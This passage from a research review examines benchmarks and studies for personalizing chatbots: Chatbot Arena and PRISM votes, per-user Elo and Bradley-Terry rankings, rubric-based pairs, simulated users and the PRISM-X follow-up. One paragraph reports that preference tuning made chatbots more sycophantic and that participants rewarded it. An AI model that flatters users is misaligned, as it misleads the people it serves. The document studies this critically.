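The case for filtering depends on whether the remaining votes reveal something about the people who cast them. PRISM makes it possible to check this without predicting votes, because its participants had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a chatbot. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each participant's statement strongly matched the persona that SynthesizeMe had generated from that person's votes.

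When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the personas, 56.1% matched the right person's statement. As a control, the researchers paired the personas with randomly chosen participants, and 46% to 47% still matched. The difference is modest but statistically significant, so the votes contain some personal information. Many personas were probably general enough to fit almost anyone, since most people want answers that are clear and helpful.

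With Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the match rate for the right person was only 26.5%, which was still higher than the rate for random pairings. So how much researchers can recover from the votes depends on the model as well as the filters. Chatbot Arena has no survey, so nobody can run the same check on its users.

### Who has used the benchmark since

PersonalRewardBench has become a common test for new methods because there are few alternatives. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues kept its groups of users and its division of each person's votes. Their results for two older methods are identical to those of Ryan and colleagues, so they appear to have copied the numbers instead of rerunning the methods. Being able to reuse results is one of the main advantages of a shared benchmark, though it also passes on any mistakes in the original filtering.

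*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both halves of the benchmark. Its reward model, developed at Alibaba, reads three of a user's earlier votes, writes a persona and a set of scoring rules for the current question, and then scores the two answers. On PRISM, the model can also use the preferences participants stated. When a user has stated none, a language model infers some from past choices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also trained chatbots on the Arena half, using the reward model to score their answers. Three other language models then rated how well the new answers suited each user, so the users themselves did not vote on these answers.

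*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a different benchmark despite its similar name, trained its baseline reward models on data derived from the Arena half of PersonalRewardBench and tested them on separate questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. The newer benchmark has a profile for each user but the Arena data do not, so a language model wrote a profile for each Arena user from the questions that user had asked.

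## The case for ranking models separately for each heavy voter

Gârbacea and colleagues use the same 2023 Chatbot Arena release as PersonalRewardBench, but to work out which chatbots each user prefers. They argue that a single leaderboard misleads most people, and that the most active voters have already cast enough votes to have their own leaderboards. They object that averaging over people with different tastes can favor a compromise, which is also the objection to pooled reward models.

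They also suggest that a platform could publish a ranking for each type of user, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language. It could also infer a newcomer's type from a few prompts and recommend the models that similar users liked.

### How the study ranks models for one user

Gârbacea and colleagues keep only users with at least 25 votes, which leaves 115 of the 13,383 in the 2023 release. These users wrote 59 different prompts each on average, and the most active wrote 380. The researchers then use two methods to rate the release's 20 models separately for each user, based only on that user's votes.

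The first method, Elo, comes from chess. Every model starts at 1,000 points. Before each vote, the current ratings of models A and B give an expected result for A:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − E) points and B loses the same number. When both models are at 1,000, E is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. If the same model beats the same opponent again, it gains only about 14.5 points, because E is now above 0.5. A tie counts as half a win. Each vote updates the ratings left by the one before, so the same votes in a different order can produce different ratings.

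The Bradley-Terry method finds the 20 scores that make all of a user's votes, taken together, most probable. It uses the same formula as reward models, and the order of the votes doesn't matter.

Elo and Bradley-Terry are closely related. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *am-ELO* that an Elo update uses a single vote to take one step toward the Bradley-Terry solution. Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, when it had more than 130,000 votes, and Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods ranked the models almost identically.

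Gârbacea and colleagues compare each user's ranking with the global one using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They leave out models that the user never voted on.

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the global ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
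| Lowest and highest user | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 80 of 115 | 108 of 115 |
| Users whose own correlation is statistically significant | 43% | 10% |

A typical heavy voter's ranking, when computed with the Bradley-Terry method, is almost unrelated to everyone else's. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection".

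### How much disagreement chance alone would produce

A low correlation can mean that a user disagrees with the crowd, or that the user's ranking is mostly due to chance. The confidence intervals above don't help distinguish these cases, because they describe the average over users, not the accuracy of any one user's ranking. The arithmetic that follows is not in the paper.

Every vote involves two models, so 25 votes give 50 appearances, or an average of 2.5 for each of the 20 models. The average user, with 59 votes, sees each model about six times. The 20 models form 190 possible pairs, so the average user has directly compared fewer than a third of them.

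With six battles, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 20 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 6). A model the user would choose half the time in the long run could easily show a win rate of 30% or 70%.

The typical real difference between models was about 15 points of win rate, smaller than the typical error of about 20. In June 2023, the Elo ratings of the 20 models in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranged from 826 for LLaMA-13B to 1,227 for GPT-4, with a standard deviation of about 110 points. A model 110 points above an average opponent should win about 65% of the time, which is 15 points more than the 50% expected between equal models.

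Now imagine a voter who shares the global ranking exactly and differs from it only by chance. The expected correlation between this voter's measured ranking and the global one is roughly 15 / √(15² + 20²), or 0.6. It depends heavily on how many votes the person casts:

| Votes | Battles per model | Typical error in a win rate | Expected correlation with no real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 32 points | 0.43 |
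| 59 | 5.9 | 21 points | 0.59 |
| 380 | 38 | 8 points | 0.88 |

These figures are rough because they ignore ties and assume that every model appears equally often. If they are about right, 115 people in perfect agreement would average about 0.6, and probably a little less, because a few very heavy voters raise the mean to 59 votes. The observed Elo average of 0.43 leaves some room for real disagreement, but much less than if perfect agreement would produce an average of 1.

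If chance is the main cause, users with more votes should agree more closely with the global ranking. Plotting the 115 correlations against each user's number of votes would test this.

### Why the Bradley-Terry figure is weaker evidence

The Bradley-Terry method has a further problem with so few votes. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which player A beats player B five times out of five. The estimate that best fits these results gives A a 100% chance of winning, which requires an infinite gap between their scores.

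The same thing happens when a user has judged a model in only three battles and it won them all. A lead of two points over its opponents makes three wins 68% likely, and a lead of five makes them 98% likely. A higher score always fits better, so there is no best finite score. Likewise, the score of a model that loses every battle falls without limit. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that this can happen even when a chain of comparisons connects all the items.

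If 25 votes paired 20 models at random and every result were a coin toss, about eight models would have only wins or only losses. With 59 votes, about two would.

The usual remedy is regularization, which pulls extreme scores toward the middle. One of Glickman's versions adds an imaginary opponent of fixed strength and gives every real competitor a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss against it. Arena's own code did not use regularization, as a maintainer showed in a reply to eduagarcia in the Hugging Face discussion *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*. Arena hardly needs it, because it has hundreds of thousands of votes. Gârbacea and colleagues used Arena's public code and don't mention regularization, so their estimates for single users were probably unregularized too.

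Without regularization, a weak model that won its only battle can rank above a GPT-4 that won nine out of ten. Elo avoids this because each battle changes a rating only slightly. One win takes a model to about 1,016, and six straight wins over opponents rated 1,000 take it only to about 1,086.

Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, and that Elo's higher correlation with the global ranking probably reflects "smoothing toward the aggregate". But each user's Elo ratings start at 1,000 for every model and never use anyone else's votes. Smoothing can pull these ratings toward equality, which would not make them resemble the global ranking. If they clearly resemble it, the resemblance comes from the user's own votes, and a method that finds almost none in the same votes has missed it.

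The two methods agree when votes are plentiful, so the shortage of votes is the most obvious explanation for the mean of 0.04, but it may not be the only one. Unbeaten models tend to be good, so even a poor Bradley-Terry estimate should keep some of the global order. A mean this low could also come from a numerical or coding problem, and checking that would require rerunning the analysis.

### Predicting a user's ranking from topics and style

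Gârbacea and colleagues also try to predict users' ratings from their prompts. A topic model, which finds recurring subjects in text, summarizes each user's interests in 10 numbers. LISA, a system that measures traits of writing style, adds another 768. The researchers then train neural networks on 97 users to predict ratings for the 20 models from these 778 numbers, and use 18 other users for validation.

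As a baseline, the researchers predict the training users' average ratings for everyone, much as a global leaderboard would. Predicting from topics and style reduces the average absolute error from 0.688 to 0.450 standard deviations (35%) for Elo, and from 0.510 to 0.450 (12%) for Bradley-Terry.

The paper's appendix shows that the researchers searched for the network designs with the lowest error on the same 18 users whose results they report. When someone tries many designs and keeps the best, part of its success is luck with those particular users, and the researchers had no third group to measure how large that part was. With 778 inputs and only 97 training users, a network can also easily learn coincidences. The 35% improvement would be good evidence of predictable differences between users if it held for new people.

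The baseline is also easier to beat than it looks, because the single guess that minimizes absolute error is the median, not the mean. The Elo networks were trained on a loss close to absolute error, so they could have improved a little on the baseline without learning anything about individuals.

### What supports real differences between users

The best reply to these objections is that the Elo correlations vary widely, from −0.32 to 0.90, and that users differed in what they asked and how they wrote. One user's prompts fell into four groups, mostly about history and government, while another's covered more than 20 topics. Some users wrote in complete, formal sentences and others in fragments. These differences in topic and style come from the prompts, so they don't depend on how often a user saw each model.

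The wide range of correlations is weak support for giving each user a separate ranking, because correlations for users with 25 votes and users with 380 should differ widely even if all the users share one ranking. The differences in topic are more persuasive. LMSYS found in 2023 that Vicuna-13B lagged well behind stronger models in coding, math and extracting information, so a programmer had good reason to rank it lower than a storyteller did. Separate rankings for types of user could capture this, and they would be much less noisy than rankings for individuals because each would pool many people's votes.

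Research on a later Arena release supports part of this view. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. When they ranked models separately for each language, the ratings spread much further apart than in the global ranking or in rankings from random groups of votes. The 115-user study lacks this comparison with random groups. However, rankings by task predicted votes about as poorly as the global ranking, which suggests that topics don't explain much of the disagreement.

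The language result also has weaknesses. Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes that had produced it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model. The rankings could also differ between languages even if voters' tastes did not, because a model that writes poor Turkish will lose in Turkish.

Moondra and colleagues report that five rankings together cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any one of the five gives the winning model a high enough chance of winning. A confident ranking and its reverse would together cover every vote, even if the votes were random. The release has no voter identifiers, so they acknowledge that they cannot separate differences between users from noise in one user's votes.

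Liu, Li and colleagues used the same 2023 votes as the 115-user study, and their results suggest that a shared ranking describes heavy voters fairly well. They kept the 42 users with at least 50 votes each, 4,321 votes in all, and used one ranking to predict everyone's choices. It reached an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. This means that in 75% of pairs made up of one battle that a model won and one that it lost, the ranking gave the model a better chance in the battle it won.

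They then added one number per voter, θ, which multiplies the rating difference in the formula. A voter with a high θ follows the shared ranking closely, one with a θ of zero votes at random, and one with a negative θ tends to vote against it. This raised the AUC only to 0.76. All voters still shared one ranking, so the small gain doesn't show that individual rankings would be useless.

Liu, Li and colleagues treat θ as a measure of ability. They propose warning or excluding voters whose θ is too low, and rewarding those who agree most with the overall ranking. The 115-user study treats disagreement with the crowd as individual taste and *am-ELO* treats it as unreliability, but a voter's distance from the global ranking cannot show which interpretation is right.

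### Tests that would separate disagreement from noise

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check that a person has stable preferences before personalizing a model to them. The most direct way is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% for pairs on which they had first expressed a strong preference and 59% for the rest. We would expect an overall figure of about 68% if people departed from their usual preference one time in five.

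Chatbot Arena doesn't ask its visitors to vote again on the same answers, so researchers need tests that work with the votes they have. Two such tests would be easy to run on the 2023 release, but the 115-user study includes neither.

The first uses simulated voters who all share the global ranking. For each of the 115 users, researchers would keep the real list of battles but replace every vote with a random draw from the global ranking's probabilities, including ties. They would then compute the Elo and Bradley-Terry rankings, correlate them with the global ranking, and repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times. If the average Elo correlation in the simulation were near the real figure of 0.43, that figure would be no evidence of disagreement, but if it were 0.7, chance could not explain the real figure. The simulation would also show whether a shortage of votes is enough to lower the Bradley-Terry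 correlation to 0.04. Liu, Li and colleagues also simulated voters, but to test whether their method could detect bad ones. They made some vote at random, call everything a tie or reverse their choices.

The second test splits each user's votes into two random halves and ranks the models from each half. A lasting preference should appear in both rankings, unlike a chance result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies people's reactions to advertising in chatbot answers, uses this method to check its pooled results. It averages the correlation (r) between halves over 100 random splits and applies the Spearman-Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), because a full set of votes is more reliable than half of them. For example, a correlation of 0.30 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.46 for the full set.

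To justify a personal ranking, the first half of a user's votes has to predict the second half better than a ranking from all the other users does. Agreement between the halves isn't enough, because they will also agree if the user shares everyone's opinion that GPT-4 is good. With 25 votes, each half contains only 12 or 13, so a single user's result would mean little and researchers would have to average over all 115 users. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) offers a formal test of whether two sets of pairwise choices come from the same distribution, which could be used instead to compare one user's votes with everyone else's.

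Separate rankings would be worth making if, on average, users' own votes did better than the global leaderboard in this comparison. If they did worse, the leaderboard would be the better guide even for people whose tastes really are unusual, because they cast too few votes to measure those tastes usefully.

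## The case for building or collecting new data instead

PersonalRewardBench and the separate rankings for heavy voters both reuse votes that researchers collected for other purposes. Some researchers prefer to create new data designed to test personalization. Some of them write pairs of answers that differ in a known respect, so that nobody has to guess why a user would prefer one. Others bring real people back to judge chatbots adapted to them.

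### Writing answers to fit one user

Personalized RewardBench, which appeared in April 2026, takes the first approach, using questions from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025). Those questions come from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a short title phrased as a question and a longer body explaining what the writer needs. The system under test sees the title and the user's earlier posts, but not the body. To make the rubric, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the body and listed what the writer wanted an answer to cover, usually about five things.

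Personalized RewardBench turns the 2,830 test questions into preference pairs. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, writes two answers of up to 100 words to each question. For both, it receives the user's earlier posts and an instruction to suit that user. For the "chosen" answer, it also receives the rubric as a list of things the user expects. For the "rejected" answer, it receives a list of things to avoid. A reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher.

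This makes it easier to tell what a preference depends on than it is with Chatbot Arena's votes. It also removes the shortage of data about each person, because the test users have over 100 earlier posts on average.

Human raters checked how well the answers in all 2,830 pairs followed the rubrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen answers averaged 0.97 and the rejected ones 0.12, and the chosen answer scored higher in all but three pairs. The benchmark's builders also report that both answers were generally correct, relevant and helpful. But the raters hadn't asked the questions themselves, so their scores show that Qwen followed its instructions without showing whether the users would have agreed with the ratings.

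The best existing reward model chose correctly 75.94% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% across subjects when it could see the rubric. Giving ordinary reward models the user's earlier posts made them less accurate. Having a separate model first predict the rubric from those posts restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

The builders attribute the gap of more than 20 points between the best reward model and Gemini to personal preferences that the reward models missed. But Gemini was given the rubrics, so its score shows that the pairs match them, not that anyone could infer a rubric from a user's earlier posts. Even a system that knew the user very well might fall far short of 98%, because the hidden body can contain facts the user had never mentioned.

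Lower scores are also hard to interpret. Good reward models reach 70% to 75% without any information about the user because, as the builders acknowledge, many rubrics include things that almost anyone would want. Even a simple classifier, given only how often each answer used 150 common function words such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. Unlike the reward models, the classifier had the advantage of training on other pairs from the benchmark, but its score shows that the answers differ in style as well as substance.

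In one of the builders' own examples, the two answers also differ in general quality. A student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen answer recommends an open conversation with the supervisor and proposes a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests moving toward more interesting topics but never says whether to tell the supervisor, so it would fail any student who asked this question. Telling a model to avoid what a user wants can easily make its answer worse for everyone.

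### Does the new benchmark predict better answers?

A reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers, so the builders tested whether their benchmark could predict this. They ran two tests with each of six reward models. In the first, a small chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model selected one. In the second, they trained the chatbot with the reward model's scores. An LLM judge then scored the resulting answers against the users' rubrics. The table compares each reward model's average accuracy on the benchmark with its rank in these two tests.

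| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank when selecting answers | Rank when training the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.6% | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 67.1% | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 67.0% | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 66.1% | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.5% | 2 | 2 |

On the new benchmark, the Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its results in use is 0.26 when the model selects answers and 0.37 when it is used for training. The corresponding correlations for PersonalRewardBench are 0.09 and 0.03 on the Chatbot Arena half, and 0.09 and 0.14 on the PRISM half. The builders conclude that their benchmark predicts much better how a reward model will perform in practice.

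Six models are too few to support this. If the benchmark had ranked them at random, it would have reached a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The least accurate model on the benchmark, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both tests. The builders also report measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. Their benchmark leads by a wider margin on these, but largely because it put the best model first. They point out that each accuracy rests on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject, which makes the individual scores more precise but still leaves only six to compare.

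The comparison's design also favors the new benchmark, because the LLM judge in both tests used the same rubrics that had produced the benchmark's pairs. PersonalRewardBench instead tests predictions of real users' choices. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to ask real users which of the resulting answers they preferred.

### Who decides what the user wants?

The main objection to rubrics is that the user never chooses between the answers. The rubric starts from the user's own words, but Gemini identifies which of them state a requirement. The benchmark treats the answer that meets more of these requirements as the one the user would prefer. But people sometimes ask for a detailed comparison and then prefer the answer that tells them what to do.

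Salemi and Zamani reasonably reply that a user who picks the best of a few answers has seen only a small sample of the possible ones, so the choice may not reflect what the user really wants. A rubric can be used to score any answer, including one not yet written. Annotators who compared 100 of the rubrics with the original posts rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average, so Gemini seems to have extracted the stated requirements accurately. But Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that users may leave requirements out, and that the most reliable judge of an answer is the person who asked. They rely on automatic scoring because bringing the same users back for every study would be expensive and often impossible.

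Another difficulty is that a requirement need not be a lasting preference. Suppose someone asks which camera to buy, and says in the body of the post that they photograph birds and have $500 to spend. A good rubric would include both facts. Their earlier posts might reveal the interest in birds, but probably not this month's budget. A system that guesses the budget correctly has inferred something useful about the user's situation, but nothing about how the user likes questions answered.

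Salemi and Zamani tested whether the rubrics reflect the individual asker by giving chatbots either the asker's earlier posts or another user's. With Gemma 2, a small Google model, the average rubric score was 0.33 without any posts, 0.40 with the asker's and 0.28 with another user's. With GPT-4o-mini, the asker's posts made almost no difference (0.471 compared with 0.468), while another user's posts lowered the score to 0.37. The asker's posts may do better partly because another user's posts are about other subjects and distract the chatbot, which would happen even if the two users had identical tastes.

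Newer methods also learn from these rubrics, so any mistakes in them affect training as well as testing. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) runs all its experiments on the same data. One method it compares generates several answers, keeps the one that best satisfies the rubric, and trains on it. The final test also scores answers by how well they satisfy the rubric.

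A compromise is to start from real users' choices. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted, while other users vote on all of them. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for questions where the asker accepted an answer other than the one with the most votes, which makes these questions promising cases for personalization. They found 15,963 users with at least three such questions. They then used language models to suggest reasons for the choices and reduced the reasons to six factors, such as whether an answer's complexity suits the user.

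Su and colleagues then built a profile of each user on these factors from earlier posts and scored both answers against it. The accepted answer scored higher than the top-voted one in 51% to 55% of cases, depending on the subject, and tied in another 18% to 26%. When an LLM judge scored the answers directly, even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the accepted answer scored higher less than 32% of the time and tied more than 55% of the time. So the profiles help, although an accepted answer may simply be the one that fixed the asker's problem. The finished benchmark, which has 1,985 users, again relies less on real choices, because one language model writes each user's profile and another scores new answers against it.

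### Inventing the users as well

Researchers who invent a user know exactly what that user prefers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Towards Natural Personalization* for RealPref, a benchmark with 100 fictional users. They used GPT-4.1 to expand brief character sketches into biographies and give each user ten preferences, plus three more that follow from them, for 1,300 in total. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics might also want environmentally friendly cleaning products.

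GPT-4.1 also wrote conversations that reveal these preferences, either directly or through hints spread over several conversations. Guo and colleagues mixed in unrelated conversations to lengthen the history to as many as about 247,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model being tested then answers a question for which the preference is relevant, and Claude Sonnet 4 grades the answer.

Models did worse when the user only hinted at a preference and when the history was longer. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences often helped. Such results would be hard to get from Chatbot Arena, where researchers can't control how clearly a user reveals a preference or how long ago they did so.

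Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions were too easy. A model could often find the right option by noticing which one differed from the rest, even if it had missed the user's preference. When they showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores were usually closer to chance. Personalized RewardBench may have a similar weakness, since the reward models it tests can also judge a pair correctly without knowing anything about the user.

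Invented users are also biased. For RealPref, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for unusual preferences, because a model could guess ordinary ones by common sense. Unusual preferences test memory better, but many real preferences are ordinary, and people don't always act on their preferences. Guo and colleagues call RealPref a controlled diagnostic test rather than a full simulation of real behavior.

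### Bringing PRISM's participants back

Kirk and colleagues took the second approach in PRISM-X, published in May 2026. They trained chatbots on the original PRISM ratings, and the 530 returning participants tried them in September 2025, each comparing four chatbots without knowing which was which.

The base chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no further training. The pooled chatbot was the same model trained on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The individual chatbot was trained on the same data but also learned about each participant separately. The prompted chatbot was a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

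The pooled chatbot learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula but defines the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the base chatbot writes the answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot in training does. The constant β controls how far training can move the chatbot from the base. An answer's score rises as the chatbot in training becomes more likely to write it, and training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

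For the individual chatbot, Kirk and colleagues added a short sequence of learned numbers for each participant, equivalent to ten tokens placed before the prompt. They built each sequence by mixing components shared by all participants, with only the proportions differing from person to person. This lets the chatbot use what it learns from one participant to help with others who have similar preferences. If L is the DPO penalty for a preference pair, the penalty in training was

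α × L(with the participant's numbers) + (1 − α) × L(with generic numbers)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the individual counts. The second term teaches the chatbot what people generally like.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the prompted chatbot. Each version used either the 8B model or a 70B model. The description contained either demographic details alone or those details plus GPT-4o's summary of the participant's stated preferences and earlier conversations.

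Participants completed four rounds, one for each type of conversation. In each round they wrote one opening prompt, read the four answers and picked a favorite. They then kept talking to all four chatbots for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100. They also gave the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. The last three columns below show averages, with ratings and prices relative to the base chatbot.

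| Chatbot | Favorite after the first answer | Rating | Weekly price | Length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | $0 | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

If participants had chosen at random, each chatbot would have been the favorite 25% of the time. Both tuned chatbots clearly beat the base, but the individual one was only slightly ahead of the pooled one. Its lead in first choices was not quite statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054), and after the full conversations there was no significant difference in how often participants ranked each of the two first. Participants did rate the individual chatbot significantly higher, by 1.46 points out of 100. By this measure, training on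 everyone's preferences together produced about three-quarters of the individual chatbot's gain over the base.

### How much of the gain came from longer answers?

The tuned chatbots wrote longer answers, and participants liked longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that participants would pick it. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual chatbot kept a significant advantage over the base. The pooled chatbot's advantage shrank more, so length may explain much of it.

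Training also made the chatbots more sycophantic (too quick to flatter and agree with the user), more inclined to act like a friend, and more specific in their answers. An LLM judge scored each trait from 1 to 10, and the tuned chatbots scored about half a point higher on all three. Participants rewarded all three traits even after an adjustment for length, and specificity had the largest effect. A chatbot can therefore do better by learning what nearly everyone rewards in a short test, without learning how people differ.

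The prompted chatbot's poor result bears on benchmarks built on written profiles and rubrics. Half of its versions had a summary based partly on the participant's own stated preferences, yet overall participants liked it less than a chatbot that had no information about them. This is weak evidence against written descriptions in general, because the prompted chatbot also gave the shortest answers. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, its disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant. They also used fairly small models and did not optimize the prompts, so a stronger model might make better use of the same description.

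### Why knowing the individual added so little

The small difference between the individual and pooled chatbots could mean that people mostly want the same things. Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a pooled chatbot can personalize without knowing who is asking. If people who ask about religion tend to prefer a different kind of answer than people who ask about work, the chatbot can learn this from the prompts. Participants who returned to their old topics would then have received suitable answers from the pooled chatbot too.

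The original data may also have included too few conversations, about six per person, to learn each person's tastes. PRISM-X doesn't show how the difference would change with 50 or 500 conversations, so it is not evidence that personalization will always add little.

A change in preferences over two years seems a less likely explanation, although we can't rule it out. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But it's easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% edited their statements when given the chance, though most of the changes were small. People's general principles might also stay the same while their choices between particular answers change, especially as they gain experience. The share of returning participants who used chatbots daily rose from 5% to 32% between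 the studies.

None of the four chatbots used another participant's learned numbers. That comparison would have been useful because the individual and pooled chatbots differed in how they were trained as well as in how much information about the participant they used. If participants had rated a chatbot tuned to a stranger 1.46 points lower than their own, we could be more confident that the difference came from using information about the participant.

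### Simulated users get the averages right and the individuals wrong

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users, which lets us check how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, stated preferences and description of their values, and told it to play that person. It ranked the four chatbots in both versions of the experiment, after reading the participant's real conversations in one and after holding its own conversations with the chatbots in the other.

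Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of chatbot pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four chatbots form six pairs. As a baseline, Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's explicit ranking with the order implied by their ratings.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favorite |
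|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 0.22 | about 61% | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |

People were far from perfectly consistent, even within one session, but they matched their own choices much better than GPT-4o did. Over all participants, however, the simulated rankings were nearly the same as the real ones, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between the chatbots' overall strengths in both versions. Averages can be accurate even when individual predictions are poor, because a simulator only has to reflect what most people like, and its errors about individuals can cancel out.

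A personalization benchmark, however, has to be accurate about individuals. In the version where GPT-4o read the real conversations, it even ranked the pooled chatbot above the individual one, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalization.

Some of the simulated users' choices had little to do with the person being simulated. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed chatbot best 45% of the time and the last-listed only 7% of the time, while real participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users also preferred safe, familiar topics such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the real participants raised abortion, UK immigration and recent news. A benchmark that lets a model invent the conversations may leave out the subjects on which people differ most.

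These results are from GPT-4o, an older model, with a simple prompt. Kirk and colleagues say that their experiment shows the limits of this common method, not of simulation in general. Researchers can also train a model on real users' behavior, as Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) did in *UXBench Pro* with data from a widely used Chinese AI assistant. Their reward model predicted which of two answers real users had chosen in 76.9% of 800 pairs without a user profile and 81.9% with one. Human annotators averaged 82.7%. The profile helped most when the answers differed in style, raising accuracy from 62% to 76%.

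### What it would take to follow people for longer

The direct cost of bringing participants back is moderate. PRISM-X paid them about £10.40 each, or £5,500 in total, not counting recruitment fees, staff and the computers that ran four chatbots at once for each person. Technical errors affected 6.7% of the conversations. Most studies of how people experience software are much smaller. A review of 548 such studies, cited by Hong and colleagues, found a median of 20 participants.

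Recruitment is harder to solve with money, because just over a third of PRISM's original participants took part in the second study, PRISM-X. They were similar to the full group in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but may have been more interested in chatbots or more willing to do paid studies. PRISM-X collected about 128 judgments per person, but each person's judgments concern only four opening prompts.

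Ryan and colleagues call for a different kind of dataset, in which users keep returning to a chatbot and give more feedback as it changes. They propose collecting it in the style of WildChat, which offered free access to a chatbot. People would bring their own questions, whereas a paid study has to ask participants for them. Paying for the same amount of data would also be expensive. PRISM-X paid about £2.60 per round, so 100 rounds from each of 500 people would cost around £130,000. Free access costs less if people want it, but it was probably a better incentive in 2023 than it is now that many good chatbots are free.

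Companies already have long records of this kind, and *UXBench Pro* is an example of what they can release. Hong and colleagues started from 71,221 real sessions and published 1,000 test cases. To protect privacy, they removed all user identifiers and had a language model rewrite every query. Each profile contains only broad categories, such as age group, region and the price range of the user's device. Outside researchers can use the data to study how preferences vary between types of users, but they can't follow one person over time.

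A project that follows people for months would also need their continued consent, and PRISM-X suggests which kinds of personalization they would accept. Participants rated several methods for usefulness, comfort and control. Those that learn from ratings or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for those that infer preferences without asking.

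## How many votes per user are enough, and who is lost by asking for them

Until someone collects more votes from each user, researchers who test personalization on public votes have to decide how many votes a user needs to be included. A higher minimum gives them more information about each remaining user but leaves fewer users, and those who remain aren't a random sample of the people who voted.

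### What each minimum keeps

Researchers have set at least three different minimums for votes per user on the 2023 Chatbot Arena release. Ryan and colleagues required five votes for PersonalRewardBench, Gârbacea and colleagues required 25 for their separate rankings, and Liu, Li and colleagues required 50 in *am-ELO*.

| Minimum votes | Users kept | Share of users | Share of votes | Votes per remaining user |
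|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,004 | 7.5% | 31% | 10 |
| 25 | 115 | 0.9% | at least 19% | at least 53 |
| 50 | 42 | 0.3% | 13% | 103 |

The figures for a minimum of 25 votes per user are lower bounds. The 42 most active voters cast 4,321 votes, and the other 73 cast at least 25 each, for a total of at least 6,146.

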